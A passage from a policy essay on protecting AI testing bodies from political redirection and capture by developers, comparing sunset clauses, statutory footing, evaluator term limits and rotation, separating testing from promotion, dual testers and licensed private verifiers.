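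The House bill falls between these two cases. The centre already operates without a statute, so if the bill became law and later expired, the commerce secretary could probably keep the centre running, rename it or close it, much as now. Expiry would restore the political dependence that the statute was meant to reduce.

An expiry date weakens a side contract only if closure is a real possibility. Take the earlier example of a firm with a discount factor of 0.9, which must spend 5 to return a favour or lose leniency worth 1 in every later year. Suppose the agency comes up for renewal every five years, with a chance *r* of surviving each time. In the last year before a renewal, future leniency is worth

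*F* = *r*(3.69 + 0.59*F*).

Here 3.69 is the present value of the next five years of leniency, and 0.59*F* is the present value of leniency after that. The firm returns the favour if *F* is at least 5, which requires *r* to be at least about 0.75. At Texas's abolition rate of 7%, *r* would be 0.93, so a five-year limit would do little to break such a bargain.

A sunset clause does more to counter fading attention, because it forces at least one public decision. But seven years is a long wait in a field where, as Mehta puts it, capabilities advance in cycles of weeks to quarters. The Senate bill partly compensates by requiring the Department of Energy to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it at least once a year. Congress could still ignore the plan, because the bill does not require a vote on it.

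Another weakness of the European review in 2031 is that the Commission will be judging enforcement by its own staff in the AI Office. The Commission must report the result to the European Parliament and others, whereas Texas gives the review itself to a separate body made up mostly of legislators.

Fixed terms can also preserve a bad definition. Under the Senate bill, the energy secretary could not replace the threshold of 10²⁶ operations until Congress approved the new one by resolution. That would stop a secretary from quietly exempting a favoured company, but it could leave the programme testing the wrong systems. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many earlier thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, although these were plainly among the most advanced.

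The House bill would instead let the centre define which systems count and revise the definition whenever its director saw fit. This suits the technology better, but the centre would have to consult developers on the research behind the definition, giving them regular chances to argue for a narrower one.

### A statute or a minister's decision

A body without a statute can change direction quickly. The British government moved its institute to another department in 2026 without Parliament having to rewrite any founding law. The commerce secretary renamed the American centre in 2025, and FedScoop notes that it has no formal authorisation from Congress. This flexibility has some value when risks are changing fast, because a minister can add a new field of testing within weeks, but a minister can also drop one just as quickly.

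Members of Congress have been trying to establish the American body in law since at least 2024, when a Senate committee approved an early version of the Future of AI Innovation Act. A bipartisan group reintroduced the bill in February 2026, according to MeriTalk.

The House bill would make the centre harder to abolish but would do little to protect it from being silenced. The director could publish test results but would not have to. The commerce secretary, acting through an under secretary, would appoint the director, and the bill provides neither a fixed term nor protection against dismissal. By October 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its research, and it could legally do the same under the bill.

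Developers would also gain some control over what the public learns. The centre could not publish information supplied by a developer without that developer's consent, and no American government body could use the information to regulate the developer's related activities. Some confidentiality is justified, because developers might otherwise refuse to volunteer unreleased models. But if a serious finding rests on material from the developer, the developer might be able to block its publication. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the centre to publish at least the date, subject and overall result of every test.

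Congress can also redirect the centre through its funding. Congress provided at most $10 million for fiscal 2026, and the House bill would authorise $20 million a year through fiscal 2032. Roll Call reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. Congress decides separately how much of the authorised money to provide, so the centre could legally exist for five years while its budget shrinks every year.

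Mehta sees sunset clauses as a defence against a government inheriting a system for reporting AI risks and using it to coerce companies or punish those out of political favour. With a sunset clause, the system would lapse unless legislators approved it again. This helps only if the legislature is willing to oppose the government when renewal comes up. Expiry might also let the same government end a testing programme it finds inconvenient.

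So far, an AI institute seems to need protection from ministers more than it needs an early end date. A lasting statute with a duty to publish, reviewed every few years by people outside the government, would protect it better than the five-year statute in the House bill. This judgement rests on only three years of experience, and the case for an expiry date would be stronger if the main problem turned out to be overly close relations with developers.

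### How long evaluators should stay

The House bill sets no term limit for the centre's staff and no new restriction on joining a developer afterwards, although general federal ethics rules would still apply. It would let the commerce secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual civil service pay rules. Losing even two or three of them to one developer would matter.

The bill also asks for regular advice on filling gaps with temporary staff from other departments or from outside government, which could include AI companies. These staff would know the latest systems. But anyone on loan from a developer would have a reason to favour the company they expect to return to, and patent examiners have favoured the law firms that later hired them. Mehta would let developers' technical staff serve in rotation on expert groups if they stepped aside from certain cases, and would make officials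 wait before joining a developer.

A term limit would reduce an institute's expertise because more of its staff would be in training at any time. Suppose, for illustration, that an institute has 30 evaluators, each of whom needs a year to become useful and then finds serious faults at a steady rate. With three-year terms, ten evaluators are in training at any time and 20 are useful. With six-year terms, five are in training and 25 are useful. The institute would need 37 or 38 evaluators on three-year terms to do as much useful work as 30 on six-year terms.

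Now suppose that every evaluator works with only one developer and, after three years of acquaintance, starts to soften a share *s* of the serious faults they find. Over six years, an evaluator on a six-year term has five useful years, and three of them come after the softening begins. That evaluator honestly reports 5 − 3*s* years' worth of faults. Two evaluators serving three years each report four years' worth between them. The longer term is better if

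5 − 3*s* > 4,

which means that evaluators must soften less than a third of what they find. If a softened finding does twice as much harm as a missed one, because customers rely on it, the limit falls to a sixth.

In this example, moving evaluators between developers works better than a three-year limit. Suppose an evaluator on a six-year term changes developers after three years and loses three months learning the new developer's systems. That leaves 4.75 useful years, and nobody spends more than three years with the same developer. Moving evaluators is also better than keeping them with one developer for six years if familiarity would lead them to soften their reports of more than about one serious fault in twelve.

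Nobody has measured *s* for AI evaluators. Abbink's experiment suggests that rotation makes favours less likely, while Leaver's study of electricity regulators suggests that short terms can make officials more timid. Rapid change in AI probably narrows the gap between the two terms, because some of what an evaluator learns about one generation of models is useless for the next. But a veteran still knows how to design a test and where developers tend to overlook problems.

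Shorter terms would also put more evaluators on the job market. In the example, ten leave each year under three-year terms and five under six-year terms, so an industry custom of rewarding lenient testers would apply to twice as many people each year. Moving evaluators between developers would not break that custom, because every developer could follow it. Only restrictions on later jobs would address it directly, and they might deter the specialists an institute most needs.

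Neither rotation nor term limits would revive public attention. Term limits could also make it easier for politicians to redirect an institute. If staff served three-year terms, an American president could replace all of them within one four-year term just by choosing different people as posts fell vacant.

### Separating testing from promotion

The House bill would require the centre both to measure AI's risks and to ensure "continued leadership in the United States" in AI research and development. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar pair of duties when it tried to hide the results of a worrying reactor test in 1971. The centre might likewise hesitate to report that a leading American model was dangerous, even if the developer had offered it no inducement.

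The European AI Office has a milder form of the same conflict. It enforces the AI Act, and under the 2026 amendments it may also run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies develop and test new systems before selling them. If the Office works closely with a company to get a product ready, it could find it harder to punish the company over that product later.

Like the 1974 split of the Atomic Energy Commission, separating the two duties would remove a motive for hiding bad news. But developers would still deal repeatedly with the testers, and a later president could recombine the duties.

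If access to models remains voluntary, a split could make testing harder. Developers may cooperate with the American centre partly because it also represents their interests inside the government, and they would have less reason to show unreleased models to a body that could only criticise them. A split would also divide a small group of specialists between two employers. These are inferences, but they suggest that a government should make access compulsory before separating the two duties.

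The House bill would allow, but not require, the commerce secretary to study whether the centre should become a separate agency within the Commerce Department. That might give it more standing, but testing would remain in a department that exists largely to promote American business. In 1953 a critic raised the same doubt about Huntington's proposal that the department take over railroad regulation. The separate EU agency that the Commission may propose by 2031 would be a larger change, because it would move enforcement out of the Commission, which also makes industrial policy.

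### Two testers for one developer

A second tester makes softened findings easier to notice. If two institutes each have a 30% chance of softening a particular finding, and their decisions are independent, both will soften it only 9% of the time. The benefit shrinks if both face the same pressure, for example because their evaluators hope to work for the same few companies.

The best evidence that a second supervisor can catch what the first lets pass comes from American banking, where federal supervisors have proved stricter than the state supervisors they alternate with. But bank supervisors have legal powers. If AI testing is voluntary, a developer unhappy with one of two testers could stop giving it models and keep working with the other.

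The British and American institutes already partly provide this arrangement, because the leading developers have agreed to let both test their models. Having two institutes offers some protection against political redirection. The British institute published its critical report on monitoring AI agents in December 2026, after the American centre had gone quiet, and no American official could have prevented it.

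The House bill would let the American centre share information and exchange staff with similar institutes in friendly countries. Cooperation would save time when a developer allows only a few weeks for testing. But if the institutes agreed on their conclusions before publishing, the public would lose a second opinion. Mehta suggests giving less credit for hours of testing that repeat other evaluators' work. That makes sense when the aim is to find new faults, but some repetition is needed to discover whether one tester has become too lenient.

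The EU has a cheaper way for one body to check another. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office has sole authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A national authority that suspects such a company of breaking the law can ask the AI Office to act. The office must reply within four months and give reasons if it decides not to use its powers, according to the text from the Council of the EU. It must also publish its decisions on whether companies have complied and name the companies.

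These duties would make inaction harder to hide, and published decisions could bring back some public attention. They would do less about speed, because a company could replace the system before the four months were up.

### Competing private verifiers

Ball would hand most of the work to private verifiers. A government commission would license several of them, and each would write its own safety standards and audit developers against them once a year. Developers could choose whether to take part. Those that earned a certificate would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) when other people misused their models. A developer would lose the protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and would remain liable for harm from its own use of its models.

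Competition is meant to keep the rules from growing more complicated and costly, and to let verifiers experiment, for example by using AI agents to monitor compliance. Ball draws on a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for "regulatory markets", in which developers can compare regulators and switch between them. As Ball discloses, Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies such verifiers would certify.

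The capture objection is that a verifier would depend on developers for business from its first day. A strict verifier could lose clients to a lenient one, and other verifiers would then have to relax their standards to survive. Because this race to the bottom would not require a slow build-up of trust, a new verifier could be as compromised as an old one.

Ball replies that a lenient verifier would put all its clients at risk. If a poorly supervised developer caused a major harm, the commission could revoke the verifier's licence, and every developer it had certified would lose its legal protection. Suppose four developers share a lenient verifier, and each has a 2% chance per year of causing a disaster that would cost the verifier its licence. Each developer then has about a 6% chance per year of losing its protection because of one of the other three. If the protection is worth $1 billion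 to a developer, its expected loss is about $59 million a year, so the lenient verifier is worth choosing only if it saves the developer more than that.

The reply is good as long as the commission would carry out its threat. But if nearly all the leading developers used the same verifier, revoking its licence would expose them all to lawsuits at once, and the commission might be unwilling to do that. Sharing a verifier could therefore protect developers. It would also give them an interest in keeping one another's incidents quiet. Since Ball intends revocation only for serious misconduct, a verifier could bias its judgements slightly for years before anything went visibly wrong.

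Ball accepts that some verifier staff would have to come from AI companies. Possible safeguards include making them sell their financial interests, keeping people who recently worked for a developer off verifiers' boards, and capping the share of staff with industry experience. The commission would also audit and re-license each verifier periodically. Expiring licences are more promising than a sunset clause on a whole testing programme, because if one verifier lost its licence, oversight could continue under the others.

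Private verifiers could update their standards faster than a legislature could, and a minister would find it harder to redirect several of them than one public institute. But a government could still threaten their licences, and re-licensing would not necessarily interrupt long relationships between verifiers and developers. Requiring developers to change verifiers every few years would interrupt them more directly, but each new verifier would have to learn the developer's systems. Annual audits also seem slow, since a company may release several models between them.

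The Great American AI Act draft would make a version of the idea compulsory. Cybersecurity Dive reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" to audit whether they met the draft's transparency requirements. The American centre would certify these organisations. In July 2026, members of both parties introduced a separate House bill, drawn from the draft, that also proposed audits (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

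Mandatory participation would stop a developer from avoiding strict verifiers by leaving the system, but the developer could still look for the most lenient one. The centre now has little to offer except its findings and its goodwill. If participation were mandatory and the centre decided who could audit the largest AI companies, verifiers and their clients would have much more to gain from influencing it.

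Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, would rather avoid new laws and agencies for particular technologies, arguing that large companies shape such rules to suit themselves and that agencies then find them too hard to update. On this view, general laws on fraud, contracts and harm already cover most of what people fear from AI, and courts can adapt them case by case. Ball, however, warns that judges and juries without expertise would end up writing the first safety standards for AI. Relying on general law would remove the risk of a captured AI institute, but most lawsuits begin only after someone has suffered harm, so courts could not test models before their release.
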